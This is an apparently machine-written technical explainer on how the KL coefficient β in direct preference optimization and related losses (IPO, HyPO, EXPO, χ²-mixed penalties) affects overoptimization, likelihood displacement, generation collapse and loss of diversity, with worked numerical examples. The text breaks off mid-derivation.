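# How regularization strength keeps direct preference training from degenerate behavior

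## Direct preference training, its KL penalty and the ways it fails

Direct preference training is a family of methods that adjust a language model using judgments about which of two responses is better. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judgments. They then have the language model generate text and adjust the model to raise the predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. DPO uses no separate reward model and generates no text during training. It trains the language model on a fixed set of comparisons with one classification loss.

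The penalty's coefficient, β, also appears in that loss, and practitioners usually interpret it as how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. But models trained with DPO and related methods can get worse while their loss improves. They can become less likely to produce the responses that annotators preferred, and under some losses they end up repeating a single word. How well β prevents these failures depends on its role in the loss, which differs from its role in the objective the loss is derived from.

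### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It assigns each possible next token a probability based on the preceding text. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. Log-probabilities here are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm, so a response whose log-probability falls by one nat becomes about 2.7 times less likely.

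Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, a model first goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate good answers. It then generates both responses, and a person marks the better one. Developers often reuse public comparisons instead, with responses from another model. In that case, the DPO paper recommends first fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so that the model starts close to the one that produced the data. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference model, π_ref, and the loss compares the model being trained, π, with it.

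Turning choices into something that a computer can optimize takes an assumption about how the choices arise. DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward r, and sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

p(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 0.5 raises the chance for the higher-reward response to 62%, and a gap of 1 raises it to 73%. Adding the same amount to every reward changes none of these probabilities. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists the ways in which real annotators break the assumption that each response has a single score that determines these chances. They can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and different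 people can want different things. No single score per response then reproduces their choices. DPO inherits this weakness from RLHF, which commonly makes the same assumption when it fits a reward model.

### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, RLHF looks for the model π that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far one distribution lies from another:

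KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), summed over all responses y.

The KL penalty is zero when the trained model and the reference model agree and positive otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues say it keeps the model within the range of text on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves variety by stopping the model from settling on single high-reward answers. A penalty could do one of these without doing the other.

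The best π has a closed form. Put both terms under one average and take out a factor of −β:

J(π) = −β · E[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)))].

The denominator inside the logarithm does not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by its sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The result is a proper distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z. The last term does not depend on π. The first is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, a 2026 paper that reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, describes the result as the base model exponentially tilted by the reward.

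Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. At β = 1, the weights π_ref · exp(r/β) are 0.54, 0.82 and 0.30. Dividing by their sum gives an optimum of about (0.33, 0.49, 0.18). The probability of the best response rises from 0.2 to 0.33, but the second response is still the most likely. At β = 0.1, the exponents are ten times larger and the optimum is about (0.983, 0.017, 0.0001).

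The rewards and preferences are the same in both cases. People choose the first response over the second 62% of the time, but the model at β = 0.1 produces the first 59 times as often as the second. This concentration is the exact solution of the objective, not a training error. As β shrinks further, the optimum approaches a model that always gives the first response, and as β grows, it returns to the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a single outcome to the expected-reward term itself. On that view, KL regularization only counteracts this pressure, and someone has to tune it to be strong enough.

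### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Computing π* directly is hopeless for a language model, because Z sums over every possible response. DPO gets around the sum by reading the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model, which needs only r(y⁺) − r(y⁻). The term β · log Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is

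p(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ(β · [log(π*(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π*(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]).

The expression in square brackets is the margin, Δ: the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected response under the model, minus the same gap under the reference. DPO replaces the unknown π* with the model in training and maximizes the likelihood of the recorded choices, which means minimizing

L = −log σ(βΔ).

The implicit reward of a response is β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing rewards in this form loses no generality, provided the reference gives every response some probability. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimum, and every family of such rewards contains exactly one reward of this form.

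The three-response example confirms the algebra. At the optimum, the margin Δ between the first and second responses is 0.5 nats at β = 1 and 5 nats at β = 0.1, so βΔ equals the true reward gap of 0.5 in both cases. β therefore determines how large a probability ratio corresponds to a given strength of preference. When β is low, even a mild preference corresponds to a very lopsided ratio.

The DPO loss contains no KL divergence. The KL penalty in the original objective averages over text that the model itself would write, but DPO never samples from the model. The reference model contributes only one fixed number per pair, the gap between its log-probabilities for the two responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore calls the KL constraint implicit, and Raheja and Pochhi add that it holds only at the optimal solution and is not enforced during training. For example,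 if the preferred and rejected responses both lose 10 nats of log-probability, each becomes about 22,000 times less likely, but Δ and the loss do not change. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) start their account of collapse from this insensitivity to shared shifts.

What β does during training shows in the slope of the loss. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes it in terms of the margin:

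∂L/∂Δ = −β · σ(−βΔ).

At the start of training the model equals its reference, so the margin Δ is zero and the push on each pair has size β/2, which is 0.5 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 0.1. A larger β pushes harder at first, but its push fades faster as the margin grows. At a margin of 10 nats, the push is about 0.00005 at β = 1 and 0.027 at β = 0.1, nearly 600 times stronger. For any single pair, the update always goes toward y⁺ and away from y⁻, and the reference model and β affect only its size.

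Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, without a weight that fades as the margin grows. It therefore keeps pushing down a rejected response that is already improbable. When summarizing Reddit posts, the trained model produced strings of the word "when" repeated dozens of times. The researchers blamed unconstrained minimization of likelihood and left the method out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons. This was the earliest hint that a fading weight protects a model from degenerate text, although the experiment did not vary the weight by degrees.

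### Reverse KL, forward KL and entropy

KL divergence is not symmetric, and its two directions measure different kinds of change. The penalty in the objective is the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the trained model's outputs. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's outputs. Entropy, −Σ π(y) · log π(y), measures how spread out the trained model's outputs are and does not depend on the reference model. The following table gives these values for the three-response example, with the last three columns in nats.

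| Distribution | Probabilities | Expected reward | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.33, 0.49, 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.02 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.983, 0.017, 0.0001 | 0.99 | 1.51 | 3.91 | 0.09 |

The two directions of KL agree at β = 1 but differ at β = 0.1, where the model gives almost no probability to two responses that made up 80% of the reference's output. Reverse KL penalizes this only lightly. Even a model that gave only the first response would have a reverse KL of −log 0.2, or 1.61 nats, while its forward KL would be infinite. This difference explains the usual labels. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls forward KL mode-covering, since it penalizes giving too little probability to what the reference supports, and calls reverse KL more mode-seeking.

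*ARMOR* (2026) tracked both forward and reverse KL during reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL penalty. Under penalties of ordinary strength, the model lost valid lines of reasoning that the reference model had, and forward KL rose far above reverse KL. An extreme penalty (β = 1.0) drove reverse KL toward zero, but it suppressed both this loss and useful exploration. However, the mode-seeking behavior of reverse KL does not always cause forgetting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a model with one mode for old knowledge and another for a new task. In this example, minimizing reverse KL can move the new mode into place without changing the old one, whereas minimizing forward KL pulls probability away from the old mode to cover the target.

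Entropy and closeness to the reference are different properties, but they are easy to confuse, partly because the KL penalty contains an entropy term. −KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals the entropy of π, which favors variety, plus the average log-probability that the reference gives to the model's outputs, which favors outputs that are likely under the reference. A model with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has exactly the reference's entropy, yet its reverse KL from the reference is 0.22 nats. A model that matches a monotonous reference has a KL of zero and is just as monotonous, and no value of β can restore variety that the reference lacked.

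### Four failures and how to measure them

**Overoptimization** is a fall in true quality while the training objective keeps improving. In RLHF, the predicted reward rises while people's opinion of the text drops. DPO has no separate reward model, so Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) plotted quality against reverse KL from the reference in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. The win rate rose with distance from the reference and then fell, following a curve that Gao and colleagues had earlier fitted to RLHF. Neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate well, so a developer who watches only those numbers can miss the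 decline.

The judge is a weak point of this measurement. In the original DPO experiments, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 67 to 70% of comparisons involving DPO summaries, about as often as the raters agreed with one another (65%). But with a simple prompt, it favored longer and more repetitive summaries more than people did. Win rates judged this way could hide some of the degeneration that regularization is meant to prevent.

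*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines **likelihood displacement** as a fall in the average log-probability of the training data's preferred responses between the start and end of training, even though the loss decreases. The paper calls this benign when the probability moves to responses that are just as good and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often raised the probability of "Yes". The paper traces the effect to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations.

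Displacement can occur at the exact optimum. In the three-response example, consider a dataset that contains each of the three possible pairs once, with the higher-reward response preferred. The average log-probability of the preferred responses is −1.30 under the reference, −0.98 at the optimum for β = 1, and −1.38 at the optimum for β = 0.1. It falls at β = 0.1 because the second response, which is preferred over the third, loses nearly all its probability to the first. This displacement is benign because the probability moves to a better response.

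Rafailov and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that the reference model has often been fine-tuned on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble samples from it. The average log-ratio on them then approximates the negative of the forward KL, and any movement away from the reference lowers it. In their runs, quality at first improved as this average fell and declined only beyond a certain point, so a falling average is a poor warning sign by itself. The average also doesn't show which tokens lose likelihood. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) measures the change in log-likelihood per token and attributes a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens that lower the likelihood of the whole response.

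In **generation collapse**, the text a model writes degenerates, often into one repeated token. Li and colleagues treat displacement as routine and harmless on its own. Between displacement and collapse they place a state called a vocabulary well, in which the probability withdrawn from the model's former choices gathers on one or a few tokens. To detect a well without sampling, they run the trained model over rejected responses, add up the probability withdrawn at each position relative to the base model, and compute the share that a single token has gained. To detect collapse, they sample text and count repeated runs of tokens. They also measure how improbable the samples are under the base model, which catches nonsense that does not repeat.

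In one run, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model ranked the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. By then, 89% of the released probability had gone to the fragment "textt", and almost every sample consisted of it. The loss in that run ranked responses by their average log-probability per token and used no reference model. Standard DPO at its usual setting did not form a well in the same study.

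**Loss of diversity** is a narrowing of the range of responses to a prompt, even though each response may be fluent and good. One measure is entropy. Another is collision probability, the chance that two independent samples are identical. In the three-response example, it is 0.38 for the reference, 0.38 at β = 1 and 0.97 at β = 0.1. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, uses collision probability and splits any excess over a target, such as the spread of human answers, into two parts. One part comes from limited data and imperfect training, and can shrink as data grow. The other is the gap between π* and the target, which remains however well training goes. The paper does not establish whether π* is narrower than human writing, which depends on the reward, the reference and the target.

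### What β could prevent, and how

Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, with almost no tuning. Values around 0.1 remain common, according to *GAW-PO* (2026), because more aggressive training can badly damage the model. In that paper's tests, standard DPO's average score on 11 benchmarks peaked near β = 0.02 and fell sharply below that, though the average does not show which of the four failures occurred. When the paper also reweighted individual tokens in the loss, performance kept improving as β fell to 0.002, so a low β is evidently not harmful under every loss.

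A lower β sometimes leaves the model closer to its reference. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter model at a fixed learning rate and found the largest KL at an intermediate β. At very small values, each preference pair pushed the model so weakly that it barely moved.

β thus has two possible routes to preventing a failure. It fixes the optimum toward which the loss would lead if the data were complete and training ran to the end, and it sets how hard and how long training pushes on each pair along the way. The question is which of the four failures β prevents, and by which of these routes.

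## Theory of the optimum: what the loss leaves undetermined when data are finite

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, wrote that it implicitly optimizes the same objective as RLHF. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods have the same optimum when some finite reward function fits the preferences best. A dataset with one label per pair usually has no such function. A preference dataset also contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and the DPO loss has no term for the rest.

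### When one response always wins

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses and a fraction p of them choose y⁺. The average DPO loss is then

−p · log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βΔ).

It reaches its minimum where σ(βΔ) = p, which means at a margin of

Δ = (1/β) · log(p/(1 − p)).

At β = 0.1, 90% agreement gives an optimal margin of ln(9)/0.1, or about 22 nats. At 100% agreement, the second term vanishes and the first keeps falling as the margin grows, so there is no finite optimum for any β. The Bradley-Terry model can reproduce a unanimous preference only with an infinite reward gap, which outweighs any finite KL penalty. In the limit, the rejected response has zero probability.

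Small groups of annotators are often unanimous even when the wider population disagrees. If 80% of people would choose y⁺, the optimal margin at β = 0.1 is about 14 nats. But three annotators will all choose y⁺ 51% of the time, and the optimal margin for their labels is infinite. Some widely used public datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair in them is unanimous. For such data, *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong et al., 2025) shows that the minimizers of the DPO loss do not depend on the reference model, whatever β is. The reference shifts each margin by a finite amount, which makes no difference when the optimal margin is infinite.

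Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that chooses among three responses, a, b and c, trained on the preferences a over b, b over c and a over c. DPO converged to always choosing a at every β they tried. They also note that DPO pushes the probability of any response that never wins toward zero. They expect this to be more common in practice, because most responses in a small dataset appear only once or twice and may never win.

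RLHF fits its reward model with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so in principle it has the same problem. The paper argues that developers avoid it by regularizing the reward model, which leaves the model underfitted and its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

### IPO and its fixed target

The same paper proposes identity preference optimization (IPO), which changes what the model receives reward for. In DPO and RLHF, the reward corresponds to the log-odds of winning a comparison, which grow without limit as the chance of winning approaches 1. IPO uses the chance itself, which cannot exceed 1. After a derivation similar to DPO's, the loss for each recorded preference is, up to a constant factor,

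L_IPO = (Δ − 1/(2β))².

IPO's target margin is 1/(2β), or 5 nats at β = 0.1. If the margin exceeds the target, the gradient reverses and reduces it. If there are only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and annotators always prefer the same one, IPO's optimum gives that response a probability of 99.3% at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 1. DPO's optimum gives it 100% in both cases.

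The following table compares the optimal margins, in nats, for a prompt with only two possible responses.

| Agreement | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 1.39 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 2.20 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.60 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 100% | none | none | 5 | 0.5 |

The shape of the loss also affects how precisely training determines the margin. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) bounds the trained model's error by a quantity that depends on the curvature of the loss and how well the data cover the responses. The logistic loss in DPO is nearly flat at large margins. With unanimous labels and β = 0.1, every margin above 46 nats gives a loss within about 0.01 of the lowest possible value, so a nearly optimal loss can correspond to almost any large margin.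 The squared loss does not flatten out. It gave better results than the logistic loss in a small summarization study, and IPO, which uses the squared loss, was also less prone to overoptimization in the β sweep by Rafailov and colleagues.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves, however, that IPO's finite target is too small to correct a ranking if the reference model favors the rejected response by more than 1/(2β) nats. For example, if the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, a model with zero IPO loss at β = 0.1 is still about 7 times as likely to write the rejected response.

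IPO also controls only the gap between two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that this does not keep either response's probability close to its reference value. An appendix to the original IPO paper gives an example with three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, that are equally likely under the reference, where the data never include y₃. The loss fixes only the ratio of y₁'s probability to y₂'s. If y₁ always beats y₂ and β = 0.1, the probabilities (0.993, 0.007, 0) and (0.0993, 0.0007, 0.9) have the same loss, although the second model produces y₃, which nobody has judged, 90% of the time.

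### Responses missing from the data

In their 2024 paper on overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues use linear algebra to generalize this point to DPO and related losses. The column vector v contains the change in log-probability, log π − log π_ref, for every possible response to a prompt. Each comparison is a row vector q with +1 in the preferred response's position, −1 in the rejected response's position and 0 everywhere else. The product q·v is the margin for that comparison, and the loss is the sum of g(β · q·v) over all comparisons, where g(z) = −log σ(z) for DPO.

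Stacking the rows gives a matrix Q. The loss depends on v only through the product Qv, so adding any vector u with Qu = 0 to v leaves the loss unchanged. These vectors form the null space of Q, which is large because Q has one row per comparison but one column per possible response.

A model that minimizes the loss can be changed to favor unseen responses without changing the loss. We subtract the same amount from the log-probability of every response in the data. This change is in the null space of Q because the +1 and −1 in each row cancel. The probabilities now sum to less than one, so we raise the probability of a response that is in no comparison to restore the total. That response's column in Q contains only zeros, so the loss still does not change. Subtracting different amounts gives infinitely many minimizers with different probabilities on unseen responses. They all have the same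 margin on each comparison, so changing β cannot make the loss favor one over another.

The paper's example has three responses and two contradictory preferences, y₁ over y₂ and y₂ over y₁. Because the preferences contradict each other, the optimal margin is finite and equals zero. If the reference gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, any model that also gives them equal probability minimizes the loss, whatever probability it gives y₃. The paper contrasts (0.5, 0.5, 0) with (0, 0, 1). The loss contains the logarithms of the first two probabilities, which are undefined at zero, so (0, 0, 1) is a minimizer only as a limit, but (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) minimizes the loss exactly.

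Even if bad minimizers exist, training may not find them. In this example, a model that starts at the reference is already at a minimum, so gradient descent on the whole dataset would not move it. The researchers therefore trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem. The network chose one of three branches at each step through a tree, so a complete path resembled a response made of tokens. The data contained a single preference between two paths. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred path, they trained the network with DPO, IPO or sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which stops increasing the margin once it reaches a set value. With all three losses, the paths in the data lost probability and some unseen paths gained a substantial share. IPO's finite target did not prevent this, although a single preference in a small tree cannot show how often it happens in language models.

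### Optima without the preferred response

Preferred responses can also lose nearly all their probability at the optimum. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and a model with a separate parameter for each response. They prove that the model minimizes the DPO loss exactly when the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some positive probability. That positive probability can be tiny, and nearly all the rest can go to responses outside the data.

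For example, suppose one model makes a preferred response a million times more likely and leaves the rejected one unchanged. The margin is 13.8 nats, and the loss at β = 0.1 is 0.22. Another model makes the preferred response a million times less likely and the rejected one 10⁵⁰ times less likely. Its margin is 101 nats, and its loss is 0.00004. The second model has the lower loss, but it will almost never write the preferred response.

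Fisch and colleagues also follow training in a bag-of-words model, which draws every word independently from one distribution. They prove that DPO moves probability away from the preferred response and toward a string that repeats the word whose count differs most between the two responses. For example, the vocabulary might have four words that start out equally likely, with "please come in" as the preferred response and "please come out" as the rejected one. Training then raises the score of "in" and lowers that of "out" by the same amount. The probability of "please come in" rises from 1.6% to a peak of 2.2% at a margin of 1.4 nats, then falls to 0.2% at a margin of 6 nats, where "in in in" has a probability of 75%.

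β affects how quickly training gets there. At a margin of 6 nats, DPO's push still has 71% of its initial strength at β = 0.1 but only 0.5% at β = 1. With enough steps, both lead to the same repetition. Fisch and colleagues write that β can slow the approach, but "it cannot alter the final destination". In this example, IPO does stop. At β = 1, it stops at 0.5 nats, while the preferred response is still gaining. At β = 0.1, it stops at 5 nats, when "in in in" already has 62% probability. A finite target therefore helps only if it lies below the margin at which the text degenerates. These margins do not carry over to real language models, which choose each word based on the preceding text, so making "in" more likely at the end of one sentence need not make it more likely everywhere.

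### Why sampling from the model changes the optimum

RLHF estimates its KL penalty on text the model writes during training, so a response that is rare under the reference model raises the penalty when the model begins to write it. The DPO loss is computed only on responses in the dataset, so it does not penalize other responses in this way.

In the example of contradictory preferences, the reference probabilities are (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The DPO loss is the same for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), but their reverse KL is 0.11 and 1.76 nats. A sampled KL penalty would therefore penalize the second model more, but would not rule it out. If a reward model overrates y₃ by 0.44 relative to the other two responses, RLHF's optimum at β = 0.1 gives y₃ a probability of 90%. At β = 1, the error would have to be 4.4 to have the same effect. A higher β in RLHF therefore protects against reward errors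 on unseen responses.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, formalize this contrast in theorems about coverage. In their main counterexample, the reference model can write y₁ and y₂ but never y₃, and a DPO model has learned implicit rewards for y₁ and y₂ that are both slightly too low. Because the implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, an error of e multiplies both probabilities by exp(−e/β), and the lost probability goes to y₃. With e = 0.1, y₃ receives about 10% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. The reverse KL is infinite in both cases because the reference gives y₃ no probability.

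RLHF cannot fail this way if its reward model's outputs lie between −R and R. The optimal policy must score at least as well on the objective as the reference policy, whose KL penalty is zero. Its expected reward can exceed the reference's by at most 2R, so its penalty β·KL is also at most 2R, which gives KL ≤ 2R/β. DPO has no such bound because its implicit reward has no built-in limit.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee good performance, meaning that the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) stays below some constant C for every response and every model under consideration. For RLHF, it is enough to bound the ratio for models within a limited KL of the reference. A language model normally gives every string some probability, so the infinite KL in the counterexample does not literally occur. But C can still be extremely large for long responses, which makes the guarantee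 for DPO very weak. RLHF's guarantee can also be weak, because a modest KL permits huge ratios on rare responses. This is one argument for replacing KL with a χ² penalty.

As a remedy, the paper proposes hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds a reverse-KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it on fresh, unlabeled samples from the model. The researchers tested HyPO on summarizing Reddit posts, with three runs per setting. Compared with DPO, it reduced the average KL of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51%. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the KL fell from 45 to 27 nats and the win rate rose from 42% to 46%. The lower KL is direct evidence that the DPO loss had not held the models as close to the reference as a sampled penalty can. HyPO needs no reward model, but it loses one of DPO's main conveniences because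 the model has to generate text throughout training.

### One β for every prompt

Other remedies keep the data fixed. Fisch and colleagues first train a separate reward model, then use a squared loss to match βΔ to the difference between its scores for the two responses. The scores are finite, so the target margins are too, and they vary with the strength of preference. The equivalence with RLHF still requires data that cover all possible responses. They also test adding a forward-KL term, which penalizes the model for losing probability on what the reference writes. In summarization tests with data deliberately biased to make length a misleading signal of quality, these methods did better than DPO and IPO, especially when combined. With unbiased data, all the methods performed similarly.

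Hu and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even when preferences are mixed and all optima are finite. They consider a reference model that already behaves ideally on some prompts and badly on others. They prove that, under mild assumptions, if training with any loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO improves the model on the second group of prompts, it must make the model worse on the first. This happens because a single β regularizes all prompts equally, and almost any set of preferences pushes the margins away from zero, even on prompts where the reference model needs no change.

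They define ideal behavior as producing responses in proportion to how strongly people prefer them. For example, if people choose *a* over *b* two thirds of the time, the model should write *a* twice as often as *b*. If the reference model already does this, with probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for *a*, *b* and *c*, DPO's optimum is (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) at β = 1, and at β = 0.1 it puts 99.95% of the probability on *a*. The exact RLHF objective has the same optimum, so the criticism applies to reward maximization as much as to DPO. A developer who wants the most popular answer would not consider this change harmful.

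Their alternative, explicit preference optimization (EXPO), comes in two versions. One adds a forward-KL term, with weight λ, to a preference loss that does not use the reference:

log(1 + π(y⁻)/π(y⁺)) + λ · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The second term can be estimated from samples that the reference model generated in advance. For two equally likely responses and one unanimous preference, the optimal probability of y⁺ is 75% at λ = 1 and 95% at λ = 0.1, so λ still has an effect where β has none. The other version uses a squared loss, like IPO, but its target is a weighted average of the recorded preference and the preference implied by the reference model's probabilities. In toy tests with a very small λ, EXPO recovered the proportions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), while DPO and IPO converged to always choosing a. Both versions also had higher win rates than DPO and IPO, as judged by GPT-4, when used to train a 2.8-billion-parameter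 model on dialogue data.

### Noisy labels, early stopping and generalization

These results describe where the loss would lead an unrestricted model after unlimited training. Each of the three common replies to them restores some influence to β or to the data.

Real annotators disagree, but their disagreement makes the optimum finite only if contradictory labels apply to the same margin. When each pair is labeled only once, no pair has contradictory labels. A 90% preference then means that a tenth of the pairs have the less popular response as y⁺. If the network treats similar pairs alike, the conflicting labels across those pairs still keep the margins finite. This limit disappears if the network can fit every pair separately, and Fisch and colleagues note that language models often have far more parameters than there are training examples.

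Formal guarantees for DPO tend to rest on assumptions that exclude this problem. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same infinite optimum for unanimous preferences, but its later bounds on DPO's error exclude deterministic preferences by assuming that the log-odds are finite for all pairs outside a set with probability zero. Its bounds for finite datasets apply to models whose scores are clipped to a fixed range, and standard DPO does not clip scores. These bounds concern how often the model raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, and this measure can improve while both responses become less likely.

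Early stopping is a more practical safeguard. Agarwal and colleagues treat it as a restriction on which models training can reach, because stopping gradient descent early resembles limiting how far the parameters can move from their starting values. Hu and colleagues argue that the reference model still influences real DPO runs because of early stopping, weight decay and similar constraints. Under such limits β matters again, since it determines how far the margins grow in the available steps. However, a single stopping time may not suit all the data. In the bag-of-words analysis, preferred responses degrade faster when the two responses are similar, so a run that stops early enough for those pairs may undertrain the others.

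The last reply is that networks generalize, so the training data constrain the probabilities of unseen responses. Song and colleagues tested this by describing each of 100 responses with 16 numerical features and making both the rewards and the model's scores linear in those features. They trained on 10,000 preferences among the first 50 responses and left the best response out of the data. During DPO training, the preferred responses in the data lost probability, while the unseen best response gained it. The same happened with RLHF. The model had learned from the preferences which features were good, and this generalized to responses outside the data.

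The researchers then removed the features, so that learning about one response provided no information about any other. They used 500 responses and drew preferences from only half of them. DPO again raised the average probability of unseen responses, but the increase no longer depended on their quality.

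## Theory of guarantees: whether KL is the wrong penalty

The DPO loss does not constrain unseen responses, but a KL penalty computed on the model's own samples does. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that even this penalty is too weak. It grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, so a model can move toward rare, poorly understood responses with little penalty. According to their analysis, on some problems every β is either too low to prevent this or so high that the model learns too little. They replace KL with a mixture of KL and χ² (chi-squared) divergence.

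### Coverage and pessimism

If a dataset contains thousands of comparisons between common responses but none involving a certain rare response, the fitted reward for the rare one is little better than a guess. Training favors responses with high fitted rewards, even when those rewards are high by mistake. Pessimism means lowering each reward estimate according to its uncertainty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two responses with nearly equal estimated rewards, where the slightly higher estimate is much less certain. A pessimistic method chooses the response with the more certain estimate, while DPO and RLHF favor the one with the higher estimate.

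Huang and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. They measure how well such data cover a model π with the coverage coefficient

C(π) = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)], with y drawn from π.

The reference model has a coefficient of 1. A model that always gives one response has a coefficient of 2 if the reference gives that response half the time, and 200 if the reference gives it once in 200 samples.

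Theorems in this field bound how many preference pairs a method needs to nearly match the expected reward of some comparison model. In a single-policy guarantee, the bound depends only on the comparison model's coverage coefficient. In an all-policy guarantee, it depends on the largest coefficient among all the models that training could produce, which can be enormous for language models.

Huang and colleagues place both DPO and KL-penalized RLHF in the all-policy group. Song and colleagues' theorem is more favorable to RLHF, but it still requires coverage of every model within a limited KL of the reference, which can be demanding. Suppose a model moves 1% of its probability to a response that the reference gives once in 10 billion samples. Its reverse KL from the reference is only 0.17 nats, but its coverage coefficient is about a million.

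### The mixed χ² penalty

The χ² divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · Σ π_ref(y) · (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²,

which equals (C(π) − 1)/2. A χ² penalty therefore penalizes poor coverage directly. It also limits the damage from reward errors. If the fitted reward has a mean squared error of ε² on the reference model's text, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives an average error of at most ε · √C(π) on text from π. In the example above, suppose the fitted reward is wrong by 1 on the rare response and correct elsewhere. Then ε² is 10⁻¹⁰, and the bound is √(10⁻¹⁰ · 10⁶) = 0.01, which is exactly the average error after the model moves 1% of its probability there.

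To turn the new penalty into a loss, Huang and colleagues follow the derivation of DPO. Write ρ = π(y)/π_ref(y) for a response's probability ratio. The derivation needs to recover each reward from the optimal ratio, but the optimum under χ² alone can give a low-reward response a probability of exactly zero, and then its ratio no longer reveals its reward. Adding KL prevents this. The mixed penalty averages ½(ρ − 1)² + ρ · log ρ over the reference model's outputs, and its derivative is the link function

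φ(ρ) = ρ + log ρ.

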